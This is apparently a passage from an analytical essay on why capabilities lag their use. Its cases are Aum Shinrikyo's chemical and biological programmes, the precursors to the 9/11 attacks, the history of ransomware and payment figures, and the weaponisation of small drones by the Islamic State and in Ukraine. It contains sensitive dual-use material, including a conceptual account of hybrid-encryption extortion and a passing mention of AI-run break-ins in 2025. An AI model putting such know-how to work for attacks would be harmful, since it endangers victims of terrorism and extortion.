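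Stephen Biddle puts less weight on new technology than the others. In *Military Power* (2004) he argues that the results of battles since about 1900 depend mainly on force employment, the way an army uses the troops and weapons it has. By 1918 the best armies had learned to survive modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, and moving in small groups while other units fired at the enemy to keep them from shooting back. Biddle tested his theory using three battles fought between 1918 and 1991, statistics, and computer simulations. He concluded that better weapons mostly help against armies that have not mastered these methods. The methods have been public for a century, but many armies still can't carry them out because, in Biddle's view, they lack the skill rather than the idea.

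### What the theories imply for small groups

All four theories were based on states, and some of the delays they explain hardly exist in a small group. A terrorist cell or criminal gang has no promotion board, so Rosen's generation-long lag should not apply. If the leader likes a new method, the group can try it the same week. But a small group usually has nobody like Moffett to protect an experiment through years of failure, and nowhere like Newport to make mistakes without consequences.

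Krepinevich notes that military revolutions let weaker powers substitute ideas and organisation for resources. His example is Japan, which built first-rate naval aviation with an economy less than a fifth the size of America's. This suggests that a medium-sized state might do the same, but Japan had shipyards, aircraft factories and thousands of trained sailors, which a small group lacks.

Horowitz's theory is more useful here because he applied it to groups as well as states. Suicide bombing, one of his cases, costs little but requires a group to recruit and train very differently. He found that older groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, tended not to adopt it, while younger ones did. Groups also learned it through personal contact, as Hamas did from Hezbollah after Israel deported several hundred Palestinians to Lebanon in 1992. By this reasoning, the lag should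 be shortest when the tools are cheap and easy to buy, the group is new, and the method does not require many people to work together in unfamiliar ways.

Biddle's *Nonstate Warfare* (2021) suggests that armed groups would take longer to adopt anything that depends on coordinated skill. He found that some, such as Hezbollah in 2006, can fight much like a regular army, but mainly when they have strong internal institutions and see the war as a threat to their survival. Few gangs or small cells meet either condition. This is compatible with Horowitz's theory because the two mostly describe different tasks. A small group could copy something like the angled deck, which one person can sketch and others understand at once, far sooner than it could copy a panzer division.

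### Whether military AI has broken the pattern

In *AI on the Frontline*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps (2025) argues that the usual delay has shrunk and that AI has gone from research to combat at unprecedented speed. Early laser-guided bombs, she writes, worked long before armed forces used them widely, because testing was slow and the services argued over them. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to pick out objects in drone video, went from training its algorithms to live operations in under a year. Developers of Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors, sent out updates within days while units were fighting.

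Her examples show that AI reaches soldiers quickly, but not that they soon use it well. By her own account, adoption has run ahead of doctrine, training and oversight. Allied forces already apply different rules for how confident an AI system must be before anyone acts on its advice, so two units could respond differently to the same data. The old gap between a technology and a sound way of using it remains, but the technology is now already in the field. New weapons have also reached the field quickly in earlier wars. The British tested a working prototype of the tank in January 1916 and sent tanks into battle that September, but it took them another fourteen months to mount the attack at Cambrai, and even then they had no plan for following up a success.

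Kreps's strongest evidence for a shorter lag is what she calls "shadow" adoption, in which units adapt commercial or open-source tools to a task without going through official channels. In one Pacific exercise, an American soldier paired a reconnaissance drone with a small piloted one to improve targeting, without orders or training to do so. Kreps worries about such improvisation because armies need to know that a tool is secure and will work when an enemy jams it, but a criminal group has no approval process to bypass.

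## Aum Shinrikyo and the September 11 hijackers

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, tried for about five years to kill large numbers of people with biological and chemical weapons. It had no military bureaucracy or traditions to slow it down, and its leader could start a new programme with a single order. But the sect lacked the skill to achieve its aim, and most of its attacks failed. The nineteen men who hijacked four American airliners on 11 September 2001 had much less money and no laboratories, yet they killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning. They used an old technology in a way that other people had described but no terrorist group had carried out.

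### Aum's attacks from 1990 to 1995

Shoko Asahara started Aum as a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The fullest account of its weapons programmes is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, who interviewed former members, some of them on death row. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, published the study.

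Asahara had the general idea of using poison or disease as a weapon early. In 1989, when he decided to have a hostile lawyer murdered, he asked his lieutenants what the strongest poison was, and one of them answered at once. In February 1990, he and 24 followers ran for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara received 1,783 votes out of roughly half a million. He concluded that people outside the sect were not worth saving and ordered his lieutenants to make a biological weapon.

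They made their first attempts within months. In 1990 members drove trucks around the Tokyo area, spraying what they believed was a deadly substance at the parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody died, and the authorities did not notice. One member fell into a tank of the substance and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness. The sect dismantled its laboratories later that year, after police arrested three of its leaders for fraud over a land purchase. It started again in 1992 with a different biological agent and released it in 1993 from the roof of its own building in a residential district. Neighbours complained about the smell and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until 1995.

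*The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a 2025 article, counts ten failed biological attacks by Aum. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, told Danzig and colleagues that any such total is partly arbitrary. The 1990 spraying could count as twenty to forty attacks, as one, or as none because the substance was harmless.

Aum did better with chemicals. Nakagawa listed twelve chemical attacks between November 1993 and the middle of 1995, many of which failed. In June 1994 the sect released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto to kill judges who were hearing a case against it. According to Fox News, the judges survived, but the wind shifted and eight people died in a nearby apartment building. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital.

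Even this was much less than Asahara wanted. About a hundred members had worked on a factory meant to produce sarin by the tonne, but it never did, and all the sarin Aum used came from laboratories. The sect had also destroyed its stock a few months before the subway attack because it feared a police raid, so its chemists had to rush a new batch, which was of poor quality. Danzig and colleagues think the attack could otherwise have killed many more people.

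### What Aum lacked

Aum had plenty of money and little trouble getting published information or materials, but it had few people with practical experience. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had done graduate research on viruses, but the programme depended on bacteria, which he seems to have known mostly in theory. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when the study first came out, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Masami Tsuchiya, the main chemist, had a master's degree in a subject much closer to his task.

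Sociologists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) defines it as skills and techniques that are hard to write down and must be learned through experience, often by working alongside others. The deck crews on USS Langley also learned largely by practice, but their captain could drill them openly for months. Marris and colleagues complain that policy reports on biological weapons tend to leave out tacit knowledge and focus mainly on who can obtain materials and published research. Some of the analysts they criticise expect better engineering methods to make this experience unnecessary, and recent laboratory trials have tested whether AI can replace some of it.

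Secrecy made the shortage worse, because Aum could not advertise for a bacteriologist and had to choose from the believers it already trusted. It also could not ask an outside expert why an experiment had failed. Endo blamed the spraying equipment, others blamed what he had put in it, and nobody could settle the argument. The chemists could at least test their product quickly. The sect also preferred to build equipment it could have bought, and Nakagawa recalled that one home-made pump "spouted like a whale".

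Aum's leaders made poor use of the skill they had. Asahara assigned authority by religious standing, so Endo, who was also good at raising money, kept control of the biological programme despite its failures. Tsuchiya, who had a low rank, told his interviewers that in 1994 his superiors chose a worse production method than his and scolded him when he objected. According to CNAS, leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, who demanded attacks before anyone was ready. Asahara's complete authority let him start and fund the programmes easily, but it also made their mistakes hard to correct.

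Researchers disagree about what contributed most to Aum's failure. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, infers from the failure of such a rich and determined group that biological terrorism may be far harder than many had claimed. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (2016) puts more weight on fantastical thinking, ideology and erratic leadership. For example, members went to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine, and the sect bought land in Australia where it hoped to mine uranium. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the CNAS research, thinks that incompetence mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task. If he is right, a better-run group might succeed where Aum failed.

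A single case cannot settle this, but Aum ran its chemical and biological programmes under the same leader, with the same secrecy and from the same funds, and the chemical programme got much further. Bad leadership affected both, so it probably does not explain most of the difference. Tsuchiya's greater skill and the greater difficulty of the biological work are better explanations, although it is hard to say how much each contributed.

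The evidence is imperfect. Prison rules limited the interviews to an hour and banned recordings. Endo did not take part, so the account of his failures comes largely from colleagues. Tsuchiya also had an obvious reason to present himself as the better scientist.

Danzig and colleagues also warn against taking comfort from the failures. Aum abandoned its weapons programmes several times but always came back to them, usually with a different approach. Nakagawa believed Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years. The Japanese police were slow to investigate the sect, but even the fear of a raid repeatedly led it to dismantle its equipment, and it lost time it needed for trial and error.

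### Earlier versions of the September 11 plan

Several people had planned, discussed or predicted something similar to the September 11 attacks before 2001, as the table shows, so the attacks are a less clear case of a missing idea than they first seem. They seem like one because the elements had existed for decades. Jet airliners had carried passengers since the 1950s, hijackings were common by the early 1970s, and Japanese pilots had deliberately flown into American warships as early as 1944.

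| Date | Plan or warning | Who was to fly the plane |
|---|---|---|
| February 1974 | Samuel Byck, an unemployed salesman, tried to seize an airliner near Baltimore and crash it into the White House | The airline's pilots, at gunpoint |
| December 1994 | Four Algerian militants hijacked Air France Flight 8969, possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower | The airline's pilots |
| Early 1995 | Abdul Hakim Murad, arrested over a plot in Manila to bomb airliners, said he had discussed flying a plane into the headquarters of the CIA | Probably Murad, who had trained as a pilot |
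| August 1998 | US intelligence received an unconfirmed report of a Libyan plot to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center | Unknown |
| August 1999 | Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the things Osama bin Laden might try | Unspecified |

The first two plans had an obvious weakness because a pilot who expects to die anyway has little reason to obey. Byck shot both pilots before the plane left the gate, and killed himself after police shot him. The Algerians had to let the crew land in Marseille for fuel, where French commandos stormed the plane. Murad could have flown a plane himself, but his proposal seems never to have gone beyond discussion. His partner, Ramzi Yousef, had organised the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center.

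### Whether imagination was what failed

The best-known explanation for why the attacks succeeded comes from *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. It identifies US government failures in imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Yet it also describes a suicide hijacking as "imaginable, and imagined", and gives many examples. In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House's counter-terrorism coordinator, ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. He said his concern about aircraft came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence reports. In March 2000 a Justice Department lawyer, apparently working on his own initiative, wrote that a fuelled Boeing 747 "must be considered capable of destroying virtually any building", according to a note in the report.

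The 9/11 Commission used "failure of imagination" mainly to mean that no agency had a routine for taking such ideas further. After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence had developed a method for anticipating surprise attacks. Analysts would think through how an enemy might launch one, list the warning signs, collect information on them, and prepare defences. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not apply this method to aircraft used as weapons. The Commission believes that if the Center had done so, it would soon have seen that the attackers' hardest problem was finding someone both willing to die and able to fly a large jet. Flight schools would then have been an obvious place to look. In August 2001 the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion at a Minnesota flight school. The CIA's director received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it did not affect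 the government's warnings.

Clarke doubted that one more warning would have helped. He told the Commission that the government received tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, perhaps hundreds of thousands, and that a warning about a suicide hijacking would have looked like another speculative theory. The Commission admits that relevant signals are much easier to pick out after an attack.

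Officials who considered the idea often rejected it. The FAA's analysts thought a suicide hijacking unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners dropped an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, partly because they thought it unrealistic. In May 2001, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* (2004), intelligence reports still described a possible hijacking as a way to take hostages and free prisoners. These officials had thought of the method but were wrong about why someone would hijack a plane. "Failure of imagination" fairly describes how the agencies worked, but it is misleading if it suggests that nobody had thought of the attack.

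### What the attackers were waiting for

The motive for mass killing existed before the full September 11 plan. Most hijackers of the 1970s wanted money, publicity, or the release of prisoners, but a 1995 US intelligence estimate concluded that the 1993 World Trade Center bombers had meant to kill many people. Groups had also found recruits willing to die by 1983, when suicide truck bombers attacked American and French forces in Beirut.

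Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, Yousef's uncle, had worked on the Manila plot. According to the 9/11 Commission, he proposed to bin Laden in 1996 that al-Qaeda train its own pilots to crash airliners into buildings. Unlike Byck's plan, this one was workable, because the attackers no longer needed the crew to cooperate. The date is uncertain because it depends heavily on what Mohammed said in CIA custody, where interrogators had tortured him, and the Commission was not allowed to question him.

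Bin Laden approved the plan in late 1998 or early 1999. By then al-Qaeda had the motive, the money and a workable idea, but no pilots yet. Two of the first men it chose, Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar, reached Los Angeles in January 2000. They spoke little English and soon gave up learning to fly. The plot recovered because three students from Hamburg had gone to Afghanistan in late 1999, apparently hoping to fight in Chechnya. They were educated, used to living in the West, and willing to die. They began flying lessons in Florida in mid-2000. A fourth man, Hani Hanjour, already had an American commercial pilot's certificate.

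The full idea probably didn't emerge until the mid-1990s, which explains part of the long delay after Byck. But five more years passed between Mohammed's proposal and the attack. Bin Laden hesitated for about half of that time, and finding and training the right people took most of the rest. Al-Qaeda could recruit suicide bombers, and thousands of people could fly airliners, but very few people were in both groups.

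Once al-Qaeda had suitable recruits, it could buy the training they needed. Commercial flight schools had experienced instructors, simulators and a standard course, and the hijackers could attend alongside ordinary students. Endo had no experienced teacher and could not safely look for one. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the whole plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000, less than a tenth of what Aum had spent on its election campaign.

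### Flight 93 and the speed of defence

The plan also relied on passengers and crew behaving as they had in earlier hijackings. Airlines trained crews to cooperate because most hijackers had wanted to land and negotiate. Passengers and crew stopped cooperating during the attack itself. The first plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. and the second at 9:03. On United Airlines Flight 93, which had taken off late from Newark, the hijackers seized control at 9:28. Passengers and crew phoned relatives and colleagues and learned what had happened in New York. According to the 9/11 Commission, they began to fight their way towards the cockpit at 9:57. Six minutes later, the hijackers crashed the plane in a Pennsylvania field, killing everyone aboard. It was about twenty minutes' flying time from Washington and had not reached its target.

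The passengers on United 93 worked out a defence within 71 minutes of the first crash, with no new equipment and no instructions from the government. They only needed to learn that the hijackers meant to kill them anyway. Congress did not create a new agency for airport security until November 2001, and airlines had until April 2003 to fit stronger cockpit doors. According to the 9/11 Commission, a serious study of suicide hijacking before the attacks could have suggested changes such as stronger doors and better warnings to crews. The doors later created a new danger. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

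Knowing about an attack does not always make it easy to stop. The Matsumoto attack showed in June 1994 that someone in Japan could make and release sarin, but passengers were no better protected when Aum attacked the Tokyo subway nine months later. They could not see the danger coming or overpower anyone to prevent it. The September 11 plan, by contrast, depended on passengers believing they would survive if they stayed in their seats, and the attack became much harder to repeat once passengers stopped believing this. Aum's chemists could have used their skill again, and it took mass arrests to stop them.

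## Ransomware

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that a criminal can demand money to unlock them. Someone first tried it in 1989, and two researchers published a sound design in 1996, but it did not become a mass crime until 2013.

### The AIDS Trojan

In December 1989 someone posted several thousand floppy disks from London to computer users in Europe, Africa, Australia and elsewhere. The disk held a questionnaire about AIDS and a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden function. Jim Bates, a British programmer who analysed the Trojan for the journal Virus Bulletin (1990), found that it counted the computer's starts. After about ninety, it hid the user's files, scrambled their names and demanded that the user renew a software "lease". An invoice gave a post office box in Panama as the address for payment.

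The damage was easy to undo because the program changed only the files' names, not their contents. It replaced each character with another according to fixed tables stored in the program, so once Bates had worked out the tables, he could write a tool that restored the names without any payment. He thought the idea "ingenious and extremely devious" but the programming untidy. British police charged Joseph Popp, an American evolutionary biologist, with eleven counts of blackmail, but he was mentally unfit to stand trial.

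### How public-key cryptography fixed the scheme

Popp's plan would have failed even if his program had been better written. Ordinary (symmetric) encryption uses the same key to lock and unlock a file, so any expert who takes apart a program containing the key can find it and publish it.

In *Cryptovirology*, Young and Yung (1996) showed that an attacker could avoid this with public-key cryptography, which dates from the 1970s and uses a pair of keys. Anyone with the public key can lock a file, but only someone with the matching private key can unlock it. The attacker puts the public key in the virus and keeps the private key, so an expert can study every line of the virus without learning how to unlock the files.

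This left two problems. Public-key encryption is slow on large files, and the first victim to pay could share the private key with everyone else. Young and Yung solved both by combining public-key encryption with faster symmetric encryption. The virus makes a new random key on each computer, encrypts the files with it, and then encrypts that key with the public key. A victim who pays sends the encrypted key to the attacker, who decrypts it and sends it back. That key is useless to any other victim, and the attacker never has to share the private key.

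Young and Yung also showed that the attacker's advantage depends on limits to computing power. A victim with unlimited computing power could undo anything the attacker could, but no real victim can break strong public-key encryption. A recent backup, however, defeats the attack. They built a working Macintosh virus that was under seven kilobytes and finished its attack in twelve seconds. So the capability and most of a workable plan existed by 1996.

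The plan was weakest on how to get paid. In the main example, the virus displayed the attacker's phone number. Young and Yung suggested that attacker and victim could exchange messages on a public bulletin board instead, and they foresaw the theft of electronic money "if electronic money is implemented". In a 2017 article also called *Cryptovirology*, they recalled that some people had told them the attack was no more useful to a criminal than wiping the disk, and others had told them no victim would ever pay.

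### Why mass extortion waited until 2013

Some criminals tried file encryption in the meantime. In 2005 a program called Gpcode encrypted victims' documents and demanded $100 to $200 through e-gold, an online payment company. But for several years simpler programs called "blockers", which stopped people from using their computers, were more common. Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga* describes 2007 to 2010 as the golden years of blockers.

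Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life* argues that after 1996 criminals still lacked communication that was hard to monitor and a way to be paid outside financial regulation. Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, provided the first in 2004, and cryptocurrency later provided the second. *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (Conti, Gangwal and Ruj, 2018) explains that Bitcoin suited extortion because its users need not give their names and nobody can reverse a payment once the network has confirmed it, usually within about ten minutes. No company runs Bitcoin, so none can close a criminal's account as a company such as e-gold could.

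Bitcoin was probably less important at first than this suggests. CryptoLocker, the program that made ransomware a mass crime, also accepted prepaid vouchers. Keith Jarvis, a researcher at the security company Dell SecureWorks, thought most of its American victims had paid with a voucher called MoneyPak, according to Silicon UK's *Researchers*. Bitcoin became more important when gangs began to demand sums too large for a voucher. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), from the US Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, reports that the median payment in 2024 was about $155,000 and that 97% of reported payments over the three years were in Bitcoin.

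Criminals also needed a cheap way to reach victims. Popp had to buy disks and stamps, but by 2013 gangs had botnets, networks of infected computers that they controlled remotely. One of these, Gameover Zeus, had been stealing bank passwords since about 2011 and had infected between 500,000 and a million machines. Sophos' *CryptoLocker Ransomware* records that by October 2013 it was installing CryptoLocker for a fee per installation. Fox-IT's *CryptoLocker ransomware intelligence report* (2014) says some bank-fraud gangs were moving to ransomware because it was less risky. They already had the infected machines and experience running a large criminal operation.

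Serving thousands of paying victims was also difficult. Each of Popp's "renewal" disks would have worked on only one computer, so he would have had to post a separate one to everyone who paid. Young and Yung's attacker would have had to spend a lot of time on the phone. A gang with its own servers could automatically match each payment to the right key.

### CryptoLocker

CryptoLocker appeared in September 2013 and encrypted documents and pictures, including those on network drives connected to the infected computer. It usually demanded a few hundred dollars. The encryption followed the principle that Young and Yung had published seventeen years earlier. CryptoLocker's developers did not have to write the difficult parts themselves because they used an encryption library from Microsoft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CryptoLocker's Ransom Haul Potentially Close to $1 Million in 100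 Days*. Young and Yung had warned in 1996 that putting strong encryption into operating systems would let virus writers use it without understanding it.

Estimates of what the gang earned differ widely. SecureWorks traced 1,216 bitcoins from the first 100 days, worth about $380,000 if the gang sold them immediately. That was a minimum, because it left out payments made by voucher or to Bitcoin addresses the researchers had not found. The U.S. Department of Justice's June 2014 press release on its operation against CryptoLocker and Gameover Zeus cites an estimate of more than $27 million in the first two months.

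The higher figure, $27 million, is hard to believe. At $700 a ransom, it would have required about 38,600 payments, or one for every six of the 234,000 computers infected by April 2014. SecureWorks thought at least 0.4% of victims had paid. Conti and colleagues found that addresses linked to CryptoLocker had received about $42 million, but at most 3,730 of the 51,766 payments matched a ransom demand. In *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2018), Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont could confirm only $12.8 million for 35 ransomware families combined between 2013 and mid-2017. CryptoLocker probably earned several million dollars, but the evidence does not support a more exact figure.

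In June 2014 the Justice Department announced that investigators from more than ten countries had disrupted Gameover Zeus and seized CryptoLocker's servers. By then other gangs had copied the method. SecureWorks observed that similar threats had existed for years but became widespread only after CryptoLocker succeeded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CryptoWall Collects $1M+ in Six Months*. Missing complements may therefore not fully explain the delay. The technical idea was public, but many criminals may have doubted that victims would pay, as Young and Yung's critics did, until CryptoLocker showed that enough would.

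### Affiliates and leaks

Ransomware gangs later found ways to make more money without better encryption. Some rented out their software, an arrangement known as ransomware as a service. The developers maintain the program, and affiliates use it to attack victims in return for a share of the ransom. Conti and colleagues noted in 2018 that such services let even a novice launch an attack. Affiliates can also buy access to a company's network from an access broker, a hacker who specialises in breaking in and selling access. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

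Renting ransomware mainly helped attackers who lacked the skill to write it. Aum Shinrikyo could not hire an experienced bacteriologist without revealing its plans, but an affiliate who rents ransomware can use a good programmer's work without meeting the programmer.

The other change was that gangs began threatening to publish stolen data. In November 2019 a group called Maze released files it had taken from Allied Universal, an American security company that had not paid. Other gangs soon did the same. Backups, the main defence against encryption, don't stop a leak, so even a company that can restore all its files may have a reason to pay.

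Of all the changes in ransomware, the threat to publish stolen files comes closest to one delayed by the lack of an idea. Gangs could already copy files and publish them online, and hackers had blackmailed companies over stolen data before, but few had thought to make this a routine part of ransomware. Young and Yung came close in 1996, when they described viruses that steal data and an attack in which the victim hands over a valuable file as ransom, but their extortion still relied on denying the victim access.

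Gangs have since refined the threat. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) reports that some contact a victim's employees and customers, and others study the stolen files to make more specific threats. Criminals also threatened to publish data in some of the AI-run break-ins of 2025.

### Annual payments

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, publishes the most widely cited estimates of worldwide ransom payments. It revises them as it identifies more of the criminals' addresses.

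| Year | First estimate ($ million) | Later estimate ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | 220 |
| 2020 | – | 905 |
| 2021 | 602 | 983 |
| 2022 | 457 | 567 |
| 2023 | 1,100 | 1,250 |
| 2024 | 813 | 892 |
| 2025 | 820 | – |

CPO Magazine reported the totals for 2019 and 2020, and Derrick's *Ransomware cashouts down 35% as victims snub demand* gives the higher figure for 2023. The revisions can be large. Schneier's *Ransomware Payments Are Down* quotes the first estimate for 2021, which had grown by more than 60% when SecurityWeek reported the new one two years later. Chainalysis says payments fell by 8% in 2025, but this compares its first estimate for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. Its first estimates for the two years are almost the same, and it expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million.

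Reports that financial institutions file with FinCEN under American law show about $1.1 billion in ransomware payments in 2023 and $734 million in 2024. Oddly, the American total for 2023 is nearly as high as Chainalysis's estimate for the world. Chainalysis probably misses many payments, while FinCEN includes attempted payments and warns that its totals may be too high. Both sources still show payments peaking in 2023 and falling the next year.

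Chainalysis also estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025, a record low, while the number of attacks that gangs claimed on their websites rose by 50%. The 28% figure is less reliable than the payment total because some gangs list old victims again or copy names from other gangs' sites. Payments are also a poor measure of harm. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did an estimated $2.5 billion of economic damage, about three times what all known victims paid in ransoms that year.

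### What an encryption test could have predicted

Suppose someone had regularly tested whether a virus could lock files so that only its author could unlock them. Popp's program would have failed in 1989, and Young and Yung's would have passed in 1996. The 1996 result would have been a useful warning, because it meant that a victim without a backup could not recover the files without the author. But the result would have been the same in 1997 as in 2012, so no one could have used the test to predict when mass extortion would begin. Someone who also watched the growth of botnets and anonymous payments would have had a better chance of predicting it.

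The test would have been almost no help in predicting the rise from $220 million in 2019 to $905 million in 2020. Encryption had not improved in any way that mattered to victims. Leak threats and affiliates probably contributed, but CPO Magazine also points to the sudden move to home working and cloud services during the Covid-19 pandemic. The annual totals don't show how much each cause contributed.

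Later changes also had little to do with encryption. FinCEN links the fall in 2024 to police action against two large gangs, ALPHV/BlackCat and LockBit. Claimed attacks reached a record in 2025, even though some smaller gangs used badly made software whose encryption victims could sometimes undo for free. Testing whether hackers could copy files out of a company's network would have been more relevant to leak extortion, but hackers could already do that long before 2019.

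## Small drones as weapons

Small camera drones went on mass sale in 2013. Within four years the Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria, was using them to bomb soldiers. They have since become one of the main weapons of the war in Ukraine. Terrorists have hardly used them in Western cities, even though almost anyone there can buy one.

### From camera drone to bomber

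The idea of attacking with a small unmanned aircraft is older than the consumer drone. In *On the Horizon* (2025), Don Rassler and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage cite reports that Hamas members were discussing model-aeroplane bombs online by early 2003. Hezbollah, which had Iranian help, reportedly sent a drone loaded with explosives towards Israel in 2006, but Israeli forces shot it down. In 2011 American authorities stopped Rezwan Ferdaus, who planned to attack federal buildings with remote-controlled planes.

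These early plots required either a friendly government or considerable skill. The quadcopter, a four-rotor aircraft, made flying much easier. According to David Hambling's *Moving Targets* (2025), the Phantom, released by the Chinese company DJI in 2013, was the first quadcopter to succeed as a flying camera, though not the first sold to consumers. It cost $629, and a beginner could use it immediately because it could hover by itself in a wind.

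The main account of the Islamic State's drone programme is *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018) by Rassler, who works at the Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. The group was filming enemy positions from the air in 2014, and by 2015 it had a formal drone unit under its Committee of Military Manufacturing and Development. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017) studied 21 of the unit's documents, found in Mosul, including a four-page report form for operators. Two of the six missions an operator could tick were "Bombing" and "Explosive Plane". The only two completed forms recorded training flights, but the forms show that the group planned to use drones as weapons at least a year before it killed anyone with one.

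The first deaths from an Islamic State drone came in October 2016, when one that Kurdish soldiers had shot down and taken back to their base exploded and killed two of them. This method was unlikely to work often, but in January 2017 the group released a video of quadcopters dropping small bombs, and by the spring it was making between 60 and more than 100 such attacks a month. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special operations forces, recalled that during the battle for Mosul, 70 drones flew within 24 hours and nearly stopped the Iraqi advance.

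Military officials believe the bombs killed more than a dozen people in all, and the attacks clearly caused far more fear and delay than death. The number of wounded is uncertain. Rassler says dozens were injured, but a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten a day, a rate that would exceed a hundred within two weeks.

### What the Islamic State bought and what it invented

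The group bought its best technology. Two Bangladeshi brothers, Siful Haque Sujan and Ataul Haque Sobuj, used electronics companies in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain as fronts to buy it. On one day in March 2015, Sujan ordered the same batch of drone parts twelve times from one company, for more than $16,000 in total, and had them sent to a Turkish town near the Syrian border.

Rassler counts at least 16 suppliers in at least seven countries. Nine were American and Canadian companies whose goods were probably for a different project, to protect the group from American drones. The other seven sold the nine finished quadcopters that Conflict Armament Research, a weapons-tracing organisation, managed to trace. Nine drones is a small sample, so it is still unclear where most of the drones used as bombers came from.

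The group itself contributed a cheap way to release a bomb from a camera drone and tactics for using drones with its other weapons. One industry specialist said a "sophisticated high schooler" could have put the equipment together. Operators also used drones to guide suicide drivers through the streets of Mosul and to correct mortar fire. The group had captured munitions and factories, and it controlled territory where it could practise.

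The group found a use for quadcopters that other owners had missed, and Rassler emphasises its creativity. But the general idea had been around for at least a decade, and the group had included bombing in its paperwork by 2015. It probably spent most of the time after that training pilots, building up supplies and making the method reliable. Others copied the method quickly once they saw it. Iraqi forces were dropping bombs from their own drones by April 2017, three months after the video, and that October Mexican police arrested four men with a drone rigged to drop an explosive.

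The campaign faded almost as quickly as it had grown. American aircraft destroyed workshops and pilot schools, DJI blocked its drones from flying over large parts of Iraq and Syria, and the Islamic State lost Mosul in July 2017. Observers reported only seven sightings of the group's drones that September. By then the Pentagon had started a $700 million programme to counter small drones. Captured accounts show that the group spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment.

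### Ukraine's first-person-view drones

Soldiers in eastern Ukraine also experimented with small drones after fighting began there in 2014. Hambling reports that some used quadcopters as bombers before Russia's full invasion in 2022. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* credits these years of practice on both sides with starting the much larger changes that followed.

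The biggest change came from first-person-view (FPV) drones, which hobbyists had built for racing. The pilot wears goggles that show the drone's camera view. Soldiers who had raced these drones in civilian life turned them into guided weapons that fly into the target and explode. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) dates their appearance on the battlefield to 2023 and attributes it to a shortage of artillery shells. A drone cost only $300 to $400, according to Just Security's *Ukraine Drone Superpower*, which also gives the earliest production figure in the table below.

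The later figures for FPV drones come from Ukraine's security council and from the defence minister, whom Hubina (2025) quotes in *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*. The figures for all drones come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026), except the higher target, which comes from TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*.

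| Year | FPV drones | All military drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 made | – |
| 2023 | – | 800,000 made |
| 2024 | About 1.2 million supplied | 2.2 million made |
| 2025 | 3 million supplied | At least 4 million made |
| 2026 | Capacity for more than 8 million | 7 million planned in January, 10 million by July |

The figures mix production, deliveries and plans, and most come from officials with reason to advertise the industry, but the growth was almost certainly large. By early 2026, Ukraine had more than 160 companies making FPV drones. Racing drones were already capable before the war. Shell shortages gave soldiers a pressing reason to adapt them, and former racers had the idea and the skill to do it. Factories then had to make enough of them to affect the war.

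Estimates of the damage vary partly because they measure different things. Hambling cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, that small drones account for 60–70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. Re: Russia (2025) cites the same institute for a figure of up to 70% of personnel and equipment losses combined. Latvian intelligence attributed 70–80% of deaths and injuries on both sides to drones, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026).

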